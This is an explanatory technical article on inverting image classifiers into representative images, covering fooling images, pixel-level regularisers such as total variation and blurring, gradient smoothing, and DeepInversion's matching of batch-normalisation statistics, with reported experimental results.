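# Inverting image classifiers into representative images and the problem of hand-tuned regularisers

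## What it means to turn a classifier into images

Model inversion uses numerical optimisation to search for an input that makes a trained neural network give a chosen response. For an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, that input is a synthetic picture. An optimiser adjusts the pixels until the network gives a high score to a category such as "volcano", and a researcher interprets the result as a picture of what the network has learned about volcanoes.

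Without further constraints, the optimiser usually returns an image close to coloured static, which the network still scores very highly. Practitioners therefore add penalties, called regularisers, to make the image look more natural. Each penalty has a weight, and Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues observe in *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) that practitioners must recalibrate these weights for each network. The penalties also change how the image looks, so a viewer cannot tell at a glance which parts of it come from the network.

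### From pixels to class scores

A colour image x is an array of numbers, with three colour values per pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, it contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier f passes these through a series of layers, most of which multiply their input by learned weights and apply a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns the logits s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that add up to one: p_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j). Most work on inversion uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so f maps 150,528 numbers to 1,000 probabilities.

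Three families of network matter for inversion. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet and the ResNet series, slide small filters across the image, so each layer combines neighbouring values and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Vision transformers (ViTs), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cut the image into square patches (196 for a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches). They relate the patches by self-attention, which rewrites each patch's description as a weighted mix of information from all the patches. A ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas a CNN has neighbourhood structure built into every layer. Networks based on multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), such as MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, also start from patches, but they replace attention with plain linear layers that mix information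 across patches and across feature channels in turn.

Many CNNs also contain batch normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy proposed in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. For each channel of activations z, such a layer computes

γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of both. By default in PyTorch, a widely used software library, each new batch moves the running average a tenth of the way towards the batch's own value. Once training is over, the layer uses the stored averages instead. A finished network of this kind therefore contains a mean and a variance for every normalised channel, a rough statistical record of how the training images activated it. Feature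 regularisation, a penalty on departures from that record, depends on these numbers. ViTs use layer normalisation, which works from the current input alone and stores no averages. MLP-based networks and some CNNs lack batch normalisation too.

### Changing the image while the network stays fixed

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. For a target class y, the basic objective is

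x̂ = arg min over x of L(f(x), y)

A usual choice for L is the cross-entropy, which for a single target class is −log p_y.

Suppose the optimiser starts from random noise, the target is "goose", and the network gives goose a probability of 0.001, about what chance would give among 1,000 classes. The loss is −ln 0.001, or roughly 6.9. Its derivative with respect to the goose logit is p_y − 1 = −0.999, and with respect to every other logit it is that class's own probability, around 0.001. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input, converts these 1,000 derivatives into 150,528 new ones, one for each colour value in the image. Together they form the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each value rose. The optimiser takes a small step the other way:

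x ← x − η ∇ₓL(f(x), y)

Here η is the step size. The new image goes through the network to compute the next gradient, and the cycle repeats. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the step with a plus sign because they maximise an activation instead of minimising a loss. They run it 1,000 times per image.

A linear model helps explain why this can go wrong. If the class score were w·x + b, its gradient would be w for every image, and each step would add a small multiple of w to the image, even though w need not look like an object. Shifting every colour value by one level out of 255, in whichever direction helps, raises the score by the sum of the weights' magnitudes divided by 255. With 150,528 inputs, that is about 590 times the average weight magnitude, for a change that no viewer would notice. Deep networks are far from linear overall,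 but they are approximately linear near any one image, so many tiny contributions add up in the same way.

It also matters which output the optimiser maximises. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who first applied the technique to an ImageNet CNN in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit. A softmax probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall, and maximising it gave them less distinct pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found the same in *Feature Visualization* (2017), but they left open another explanation, that the softmax may be harder to optimise through.

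### Three kinds of inversion

The procedure above, called class inversion, seeks an image that gets a high score for one class. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, uses the same update but targets a single neuron, a channel (the same filter at all positions) or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) inside the network. These targets usually have no labels, so people have to infer what they represent from the images.

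Representation inversion starts from a real image x₀. The network turns x₀ into a list of internal activations Φ(x₀) at some layer, and the optimiser looks for another image whose activations match:

minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² over x

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used representation inversion to find out how much information about a photograph is preserved at each depth of a CNN. Unlike class inversion and feature visualisation, representation inversion has an original image to compare with the result, so errors in the reconstruction give clues about what the layer has discarded.

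The literature uses terminology loosely. Zhu and Cangelosi apply "activation maximisation" to class logits as well as internal channels. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) does the same and reserves "feature inversion" for reconstruction from activations. In privacy research, including *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025), "model inversion" means an attack that recovers private training data from a model.

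### Why there is no single answer

A classifier has to discard information. It should label two photographs of geese "goose" even if they differ in lighting, pose and background. A network that does this maps very different inputs to nearly the same output, so inverting it cannot restore the discarded details.

In a single linear layer with weight matrix W, the inputs x and x + v produce identical outputs whenever Wv = 0. If the layer has more inputs than outputs, there are infinitely many such vectors v. For a whole network, *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the images with d input values that receive exactly the same confidence for a class form a surface of dimension d − 1, provided that the confidence is a smooth function whose gradient does not vanish there. For images with 150,528 input values, fixing the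 confidence therefore leaves 150,527 degrees of freedom.

They also walked along such surfaces. Starting from a photograph of a goose, their algorithm steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, but removes the part of each step that lies along the gradient, so that the confidence in "goose" hardly changes. A small correction then makes up for any loss of confidence. The walk ends at an image that a person would call a dog but a ResNet-50 still classifies as a goose with very high confidence. Over about 1,000 source images with five targets each, the final images had a mean structural similarity of 0.990 to their targets, on a scale where 1 means identical.

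The end points look like ordinary adversarial examples, which are natural images with a tiny perturbation that flips the label. What is new is the path to them from the source image. The ResNet-50's confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the source image to the end point, whereas it drops to nearly zero partway along the line to a standard adversarial example. The images the model classifies as "goose" therefore form a connected region that reaches from real geese to near-copies of photographs from other classes.

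Matching a whole layer of activations constrains an image much more than matching one score, but visibly different images can still match. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed five such images from a single code of 1,000 numbers taken just before the softmax, all practically equivalent to the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and generated images that matched the activations of natural images at successive stages of ten visual networks. People then sorted the generated images into 16 categories. They did well on images matched at early stages and close to chance on those matched at the latest, though the networks classified the generated images as readily as the originals.

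Mathematically, the solution to an inversion problem is a set of images, and *Readout Representation* (2025) defines it that way. The image an optimiser returns from this set depends on the starting image, the regulariser and the assumed prior, as Shu (2026) notes in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*. Shu replaces the search with a method that traces a feature back through the computation that produced it. This method needs a source image, which class inversion does not have.

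### The fooling images of 2014

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration that a classifier can be highly confident about an unrecognisable image. The experiment used AlexNet, a CNN whose first guess was wrong on 42.6% of ImageNet test images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started with the average ImageNet picture plus faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range, and followed the gradient to raise the softmax probability of a chosen class. The confidence soon passed 99.99%, but the images remained unrecognisable. The same network's median confidence on 50,000 real validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those it classified correctly.

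Evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps those that score best, also found unrecognisable pictures with high scores, without using gradients. Median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations when the search mutated pixels independently, and 88.11% after 5,000 generations when it used an encoding that favours regular patterns.

Nguyen and colleagues then added constraints to the gradient method. In one version they subtracted the ImageNet mean from the image and multiplied the result by 0.99 at every step. This is equivalent to penalising the image's squared size, because the derivative of λ‖x‖² is 2λx, so a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 2ηλ. Average confidence fell to 98.591%, and the images became more recognisable. Another version combined weaker shrinkage with a slight blur after each step, and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. In the last version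 they lowered the learning rate and blurred a little more. Many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the images were clearer. The amount of shrinking and blurring doesn't depend on the size of the gradient step, so lowering the learning rate made the constraints stronger relative to the gradient. Even with these constraints, different initial noise led to different final images.

Their leading explanation was that a classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. It does not estimate p(x), the probability of the image itself, so nothing lowers its confidence on images unlike any photograph. Retraining with "fooling images" as an extra class helped only partly at best. On ImageNet, it reduced the median confidence that new evolutionary runs could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But with a small network for handwritten digits, evolution still found new fooling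 images after 15 rounds of retraining.

The phenomenon also occurs in models much newer than AlexNet. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) ran a root-finding algorithm on two vision transformers that they had fine-tuned on handwritten digits, ViT-tiny and a model built on the much larger DINOv3. For every digit, they obtained random-looking images that were assigned a probability of at least 0.9 of being that digit. The DINOv3 images looked even more random than the ViT-tiny ones, although DINOv3 was the more accurate classifier, at 99.8% against 95.7%. A comparison of two models on an easy dataset proves little, but it suggests that better accuracy and a newer architecture are not enough to make unconstrained inversion produce recognisable images.

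### Adding an image prior

If the network does not supply p(x), something else has to. An image prior is any assumption about what natural images look like that enters the inversion, and the usual way to bring it in is a second term in the objective:

x̂ = arg min over x of L(f(x), y) + λ R(x)

The regulariser R gives a large value to images with unwanted properties, and the penalty weight λ sets how much R counts relative to the main objective. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote representation inversion in this form, with a distance between activations in place of the class loss. *Hypersolid* (2026) still uses this form to reconstruct images from a network's embeddings, minimising the mismatch plus λ times the total variation, with λ = 2. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ.

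One way to read the formula is through Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an image given a class is proportional to p(y|x) · p(x). Taking negative logarithms gives −log p(y|x) − log p(x), where the first term is the cross-entropy loss and the second corresponds to R. If R were the negative log-probability of natural images, λ would be 1. Practical regularisers are crude substitutes with their own units, and no theory fixes their weight, so people set it by hand. At λ = 0 the objective is the unconstrained one that produced the fooling images. As λ grows, the network has less influence, and in the limit the optimiser returns whichever image has the lowest penalty, which for total variation is an image of a single colour.

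## Penalising unnatural pixels

The simplest regularisers depend only on the image's pixel values. They need no training data or second network, and computing their gradients takes almost no time compared with a pass through the classifier. Some limit how large the values can become, and others how much neighbouring pixels can differ.

### Keeping pixel values in range

Simonyan and colleagues used the squared norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the colour values. With S_y(x) as the logit for class y, they searched for

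x̂ = arg max over x of S_y(x) − λ‖x‖²

They had trained their network on images minus the average ImageNet training image, so x = 0 represents that average. The search started there, and they added the average back at the end. The penalty therefore pulls the picture towards the average image, which has almost no detail.

Squaring penalises extreme values heavily, so one value of 100 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred values of 10. This discourages isolated pixels that are very bright or very dark. It also reduces the contrast of good images, because it pulls every pixel towards the average.

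The squared norm does much less to reduce noise. In a linear model, where the score is w·x + b, the best image is x = w/(2λ). Doubling λ halves the contrast and leaves the pattern unchanged, so if w looks like noise, the image looks like noise for every λ. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the penalty also has some effect on the pattern. Simonyan and colleagues obtained some recognisable features this way, including dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

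Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the square with a higher power:

R_α(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6

Under the squared norm, halving the value of a pixel at the edge of the normal range divides its penalty by 4, and doubling the value multiplies the penalty by 4. With α = 6, the factor is 64 in both cases. The penalty is therefore almost flat inside the normal range and very steep outside it, so an image with ordinary contrast is penalised little.

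How much a limit on pixel values matters depends on the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that in networks with normalisation layers, rescaling the whole image has no effect on the output, so the main objective does not fix the range. In networks without such layers, a wider range directly raises the activations, and the optimiser can raise the score by increasing the contrast. They combined the α-norm with a hard ceiling at twice the typical pixel strength, because pixels tended to saturate with the ceiling alone.

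All these penalties treat each pixel separately, so randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels would produce static with the same norm.

### Total variation

The gradient also tends to produce static. According to *Feature Visualization*, one important cause is that many CNN layers subsample, either by moving their filters several pixels at a time or by pooling neighbouring values into one. Backpropagation through such a layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

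Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offer another possible cause as a tentative hypothesis. In the first layer of networks similar to AlexNet, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. For fine patterns to have a comparable influence on the next layer, their connections probably need larger weights. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the gradient would contain too much fine detail.

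Total variation penalises fine detail directly, by comparing each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R_TV(x) = Σ over i, j of [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2)

Here i is the row and j is the column, and the sum runs over each colour channel in turn. Standard total variation has β = 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi treated β as adjustable, and its value greatly affects the picture.

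For a single row of pixels, the formula becomes Σⱼ |x_{j+1} − x_j|^β. The table gives the penalty on four short rows for three values of β.

| Row of pixels | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Strong noise: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Faint noise: 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 1.26 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

With β = 1, the edge and the ramp get the same penalty. The penalty depends only on the total rise, however abrupt it is, so sharp edges survive. Noise gets a large penalty because its values keep going up and down.

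This insensitivity to sharpness causes a problem when the network subsamples. Suppose the activation depends mainly on the values at a grid of sample points several pixels apart. The optimiser has to make those points bright, but the pixels in between can vary with little effect on the activation. Along one row, the penalty for a sudden jump at a sample point is no higher than for a gradual slope. In two dimensions the jump has a lower penalty, because a small bright spot has a shorter boundary than a large one. With β = 1, a single pixel of value 1 on a background of zeros has a penalty of 3.41. Softening it by giving its four neighbours the value 0.25 raises the penalty to 4.70. The solution with the lowest penalty is therefore a flat image with a spike at each sample point, and Mahendran and Vedaldi observed such spikes when they inverted an early layer of a CNN.

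With β = 2, the same softening lowers the penalty from 4 to 3, so the optimiser spreads each spike over its surroundings, but it also blurs real edges. A ramp of n equal steps has 1/n the penalty of a sharp edge of the same height, so blurring an edge always lowers the penalty, and the picture looks washed out. Setting β = 1.5 also removed the spikes, but the image was still blurrier than with β = 1. Values below 1 match the statistics of edges in natural photographs better, but they make spikes worse, since a jump then has a smaller penalty than a ramp.

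Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 as their default. They later noted that this is a quadratic norm and no longer total variation in the strict sense. It penalises high frequencies, so halving the width of a pattern's stripes at the same amplitude roughly quadruples the penalty. It also penalises faint noise only a tenth as much as β = 1 does in the table, which is a drawback because many tiny changes can add up to a high class score.

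When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the penalty's weight, they could still match the activations of deep layers very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. They used larger weights for deeper layers.

In the 2016 study, Mahendran and Vedaldi also asked 13 people unfamiliar with this research which images were easier to understand. The images were reconstructions of 25 photographs from four layers of AlexNet, made with no, weak or strong regularisation. Each question showed two strengths side by side. At least a little regularisation helped at every layer, and people strongly favoured the strong setting for the deepest. For the deepest layers, however, the setting made little difference to how closely the distribution of edge strengths in the reconstructions matched that in the original photographs, so this simple measure of naturalness did not capture what made those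 images easier to understand. The study tested only readability, and an image can become more readable without becoming a better record of what the network responds to.

### Blurring, shrinking and clipping between steps

A regulariser need not be a term in the objective. Yosinski and colleagues alternated between a gradient step and an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η ∇ₓa(x))

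Here a(x) is the activation they wanted to raise, such as a class logit. This form is more flexible than a penalty, because r need not correspond to the gradient of any function. They tried four operations on a network almost identical to AlexNet.

Decay multiplies the image by 1 − θ, the same shrinking as in the fooling-image experiments. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which suppresses high frequencies. Because blurring is relatively slow, the method applies it only every few steps. Applying a one-pixel-wide blur 25 times is equivalent to applying a five-pixel-wide blur once. Features added early are blurred more times than recent ones, so the final image can contain both coarse shapes and fine detail.

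The other two operations set weak pixels to zero to keep areas far from the main object empty. Without them, these areas gradually acquire some pattern, because the gradient is almost never exactly zero and even distant pixels can raise the activation a little. One operation removes the pixels with the smallest norm across the three colours, and the other removes those that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would mean deleting every pixel in turn and running the network again, or 51,529 runs for an image of 227 by 227 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues instead used a linear approximation that needs only one backward pass. It multiplies each colour value by its gradient, adds up the three colours and takes the absolute value.

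Each operation helped on its own, but they worked better together. Too much decay made the optimisation fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. With four operations and five settings, the researchers had no formula for a good combination. They generated images with 300 random combinations, looked at the results and kept four that complemented one another:

| Setting | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
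|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay per step | none | 0.3 | 0.0001 | none |
| Blur width | 0.5 | no blur | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Steps between blurs | 4 | no blur | 4 | 4 |
| Pixels clipped by norm | 50% | 20% | none | none |
| Pixels clipped by contribution | none | none | none | 90% |

These widely varying settings produced very different pictures. For the class "gorilla", the first combination produced a sparse set of important regions, the second high-frequency patterns, and the third smoother, low-frequency shapes. With a decay of 0.3, less than 3% of a gradient's contribution remains after ten steps, so the image consists mostly of the last few gradients. With a decay of 0.0001, about 90% remains after 1,000 steps. Yosinski and colleagues considered the third combination the best single one, but recommended looking at all four together.

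This is sensible advice, because a feature that appears under very different constraints is less likely to be a product of any one of them. But the researchers judged the results of their search only by eye. They kept settings that made the images recognisable, so their idea of what a gorilla should look like influenced the choice of prior. They also hand-picked the most interpretable images for several illustrations.

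### The DeepDream objective

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, presented the work that became DeepDream, a Google program best known for exaggerating the patterns that a network detects in a photograph. The same procedure can start from noise and aim for a class. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, write this version as

minimise L(f(x), y) + α_tv R_TV(x) + α_ℓ2 R_ℓ2(x)

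where R_TV is the total variation and R_ℓ2 penalises the norm of the image. The two penalties complement each other. Total variation ignores overall brightness, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves all the differences unchanged. The norm limits brightness and contrast but ignores the arrangement of the pixels.

The second penalty needs its own weight. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, Yin and colleagues used α_tv = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and α_ℓ2 = 3 × 10⁻⁸. They found these values by grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list, while tuning their own method, which adds a third penalty. They judged the combinations by the accuracy of a second network trained on the synthetic images. This is more objective than judging pictures by eye, but it measures how useful the images are for training rather than how well they represent the first network.

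Yin and colleagues found that the two pixel penalties made the optimisation more stable. The resulting images were still very different from natural ones and were poor training material.

### Smoothing the gradient instead of the image

Standard total variation is awkward to optimise. Its derivative divides by the size of the local difference between pixels, so it is undefined wherever neighbouring pixels are equal, as they are in the flat regions the penalty produces. Programmers can add a small constant to the denominator or use a more complicated solver. Blurring avoids the problem but softens edges.

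Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a method as easy as blurring that would preserve more detail. They first showed that applying a Gaussian blur after each step has the same effect as a total variation penalty with β = 2. This penalty is based on the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and gradient descent on it moves each pixel towards the average of its neighbours, which gradually blurs the image.

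Their alternative is to smooth the gradient before adding it to the image:

x ← x − η S_γ ∗ ∇ₓL

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which slides a filter across the image, and S_γ is a Sobolev filter. It is named after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their slopes as well as their values. Abrupt changes therefore count as large steps, which makes the steepest direction smoother. The filter divides a component of frequency ω by 1 + γω². A Gaussian filter multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which shrinks high frequencies much more. With γ = 1 and σ² = 2, both filters treat broad shapes alike, but a pattern that repeats about every three pixels keeps 20% of its strength under the Sobolev filter and 2% under the Gaussian.

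When Baust and colleagues generated images for the class "king crab" from VGG19, a CNN with 19 layers of weights, the Sobolev filter gave crisper details than the Gaussian. Filtering only the gradient produced nothing but fine detail. Filtering the image itself, with or without filtering the gradient too, also produced larger structures. Some of these images included people holding the crab, as ImageNet photographs of this class often do. A smoothing filter contains no information about people, so they must have come from the network.

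To compare the methods, Baust and colleagues took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, reconstructed it from a deep layer of one network and used another network to classify the result. DenseNet121, a deeper CNN, correctly classified 44.0% of the VGG19 reconstructions made with total variation, 43.5% of those made with a filtered gradient and 13.8% of those made by filtering both the gradient and the image. VGG19 correctly classified 5.9%, 4.5% and 10.4% of the corresponding DenseNet121 reconstructions. Filtering the gradient is thus a convenient substitute for total variation, with similar results, but whether it helps to filter the image too depends on the network. The method also still needs tuning. For class images, Baust and colleagues kept the filter the same size across three networks, but used an initial step size of 5 for two of them and 60 for the third.

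*Feature Visualization* questions whether smoothing the gradient counts as regularisation. If the gradient keeps pushing towards a high-frequency pattern, the pattern will still form, only more slowly. Smoothing changes the route the optimiser takes, and therefore which of the many solutions it reaches first, but unlike a penalty on the image, it doesn't change which images minimise the loss.

### What smoothness leaves out

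Pixel penalties rule out static well but describe natural images poorly. Total variation usually gives a better score to a blurred photograph than to the sharp original. *Feature Visualization* notes that suppressing high frequencies removes real edges along with the noise. Filters that blur less across strong edges help slightly, but they need another setting to define a strong edge.

The penalties also contain no information about objects. Turning a photograph upside down leaves its squared norm unchanged, and its total variation too if β = 2. Moving an ear from a fox's head to an empty patch of sky hardly changes either penalty. If the misplaced ear does not lower the classifier's score, nothing else will correct it.

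The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved show that this is a practical problem. Many of these high-scoring but unrecognisable images are regular patterns with large areas of even colour, which would do far better than static on total variation. They often contained a few characteristic features of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Many repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly, so the repetition was helping the score. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn local features more than the overall structure of objects.

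Repetition also occurs with the total variation penalty. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a flamingo from the last layers of AlexNet, they obtained several flamingos, or parts of them, in different positions and sizes. The copies appear because the deep layers respond in nearly the same way wherever the parts are. The penalty does not favour extra copies, since each one adds edges.

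Pixel penalties contain no information about particular objects, so if a recognisable object appears, the penalty cannot have supplied it. This makes the images easier to interpret. Yosinski and colleagues found that beetles in their images had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, far beyond the range of a blur one pixel wide. They argued that a classifier stores more about an object than it needs to distinguish it from others, such as a jaguar's four legs, to some extent, as well as its spots. They thought earlier attempts had produced unrealistic images partly because the priors were too weak to reveal this information.

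Similar reasoning applies to colour. Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions had large green areas. They attributed these to the network because their penalty treats all colour channels equally.

Missing detail in an inverted image is hard to interpret. If a leopard's fur looks smooth and blotchy, the network may be insensitive to individual hairs, or the penalty may have erased them. The only way to find out is to repeat the inversion with a weaker penalty, which also lets some of the noise back in.

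## Matching the feature statistics stored in the network

Pixel penalties cannot distinguish a plausible fox from a scrambled one, because they contain no information about objects. A more informative prior needs some record of how real photographs activate the network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, trace this idea to 2016, when Lopes and colleagues reconstructed training data from saved summaries of a network's activations. Someone had to compute those summaries while the data was still available. In 2019, two groups realised that batch normalisation layers already contain such a summary. Yin and colleagues named their method DeepInversion, and Haroush, Hubara and colleagues presented theirs in *The Knowledge Within*. Both groups wanted synthetic images for compressing a network without its training data, so they mostly tested whether the images helped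 with that.

### From a batch of noise to a batch of images

DeepInversion starts with a batch of images that consist of random noise, each with its own target class. At every step, the whole batch passes through the fixed network. At each batch normalisation layer, the program computes the mean and variance of every channel, over all the images in the batch and all positions within them. It then measures how far these values are from the stored ones:

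R_feature(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − μ̂_l‖₂ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − σ̂²_l‖₂

Here x is the batch and l is the layer. The vectors μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) hold the batch's per-channel means and variances, and μ̂_l and σ̂²_l hold the stored averages. The norm ‖·‖₂ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. DeepInversion multiplies this feature regularisation by a weight α_f and adds it to the DeepDream objective, alongside the two pixel penalties.

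The optimiser updates all the images in a batch together. Yin and colleagues used batches of 256 images and 2,000 updates for CIFAR-10, and batches of 1,216 images and 20,000 updates for ImageNet. The method has one more weight to set than DeepDream, α_f, and a value that suits one dataset can be far too large for the other.

A mean and a variance describe a distribution completely only if its shape is known. Yin and colleagues assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Haroush and colleagues make the same assumption, but they compare the two bell curves by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a channel with stored mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂, and batch values μ and σ, it equals

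ln(σ/σ̂) + (σ̂² + (μ̂ − μ)²) / (2σ²) − ½

Dividing by σ² makes a given gap between the means count for less in a channel whose values vary widely. DeepInversion's formula has no such scaling, so channels with large activations dominate it. Neither formula accounts for combinations of channels, so in principle a batch could match every stored value and still combine features that never occur together in photographs.

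### Why one image is not enough

The stored values should be matched across a batch of images rather than by each image alone. Suppose a channel responds to feathers and, for simplicity, each training image gives it one value: 5 for the tenth of the images that show a bird, and 0 for the rest. The stored mean is then 0.5 and the stored variance 2.25. A single convincing image of a goose has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0, so its penalty is 4.5 + 2.25 = 6.75, and the optimiser can reduce this by weakening the feathers. A batch with one goose and nine images without birds matches both stored values exactly, with the feathers at full strength.

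A batch of ten goose images would have the same problem as a single one. Haroush and colleagues note that the target classes affect a batch's statistics, and that the optimiser has to compensate for whichever classes are present. It therefore makes sense to mix classes in roughly the same proportions as the training data. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a batch typically has as many images as there are classes in dataset distillation, which condenses a large dataset into a few synthetic images for training other networks.

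Sharing a penalty also makes the images depend on one another. The gradient for the goose image includes the means and variances of the whole batch, so the final image depends partly on which other images the optimiser adjusted at the same time.

The feather example also shows a weakness of the Gaussian assumption. If five of the ten images gave the channel 2 and the other five gave it −1, the mean and variance would again be 0.5 and 2.25, so the penalty would be zero even though no training image produced 2 or −1.

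### How much the images improve

Yin and colleagues used DeepInversion to generate images from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then had four other ImageNet networks classify them. They did the same with DeepDream images, which they made without the feature term. The table shows how often each network chose the intended class.

| Network | DeepInversion | DeepDream |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the inverted network) | 100% | 100% |
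| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

The other four networks had no part in the optimisation, so the DeepInversion images cannot depend mainly on quirks of one ResNet-50. They may still depend on quirks that all five networks share.

Yin and colleagues also computed the Inception score, which is high if a separate classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. DeepInversion scored 60.6 and DeepDream 6.2. SAGAN, a generative model trained on real photographs, scored 52.5 at a lower resolution, and the stronger BigGAN scored 178.0.

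In experiments on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added the penalties one at a time, which isolates the effect of the feature term. They trained a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the inverted network, the teacher, using only synthetic images, and then tested the student on real images. With VGG-11 as both teacher and student, the student reached 13.55% accuracy when the images were optimised for the class loss alone, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Adding the pixel penalties raised this to 36.59%, and adding the feature term raised it to 84.16%, compared with 92.34% for the teacher. With a ResNet-34 as teacher and a ResNet-18 as student, the feature term raised the student's accuracy from 29.98% to 91.43%.

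DeepInversion images of the same class tend to resemble one another. A variant called Adaptive DeepInversion makes them more diverse by adding a penalty when teacher and student agree:

R_compete(x) = 1 − JS(p_T(x), p_S(x))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities and largest when no class gets probability from both. The optimiser therefore favours images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not. As the student learns from these images, the optimiser must produce new ones. This raised student accuracy to 90.78% for the VGG-11 pair and 93.26% for the ResNet pair. When Yin and colleagues applied the variant to ImageNet, hands began to appear in images of handheld computers. The extra variety helps training but makes the pictures harder to interpret, because the student's weaknesses influence which features appear.

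DeepInversion is also slow. Yin and colleagues needed 2,800 hours on V100 graphics processors to make 215,000 ImageNet images, or about 47 seconds per image. They cut the time by a factor of 10.7 by first optimising the images at 112 by 112 pixels, then enlarging them and finishing at full resolution.

### What the statistics add to the picture

The stored averages are part of the network, but the classifier uses them only as constants for rescaling its activations. The goose score does not reward an image for having typical statistics. The penalty adds that preference, and its target is the same for every class, so not everything the averages contribute to the image is something the network has learned about geese.

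Matching stored statistics can go wrong with CLIP, a model trained to pair web images with their captions. In *Open-Vocabulary Customization from CLIP via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train smaller models from CLIP without its data, but found that existing methods failed because they relied on CLIP's batch normalisation statistics. In their conference slides, they report that these statistics tend to encode facial features. Web images often include people even if the captions do not mention them, so matching the statistics pulls generated images of any class towards faces. Wei and colleagues conclude that such methods work only if the stored distribution is close to that of the images on which the new model will be tested.

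With ImageNet the mismatch is less obvious, but the stored values still describe an average. Ma and colleagues found that real images whose statistics were further from the stored values generally had a higher classification loss, which suggests that the stored values describe typical, easy examples best. FADRM, an existing method that matches these values, produced images of nearly constant difficulty, whereas real images of the same class range from easy to hard.

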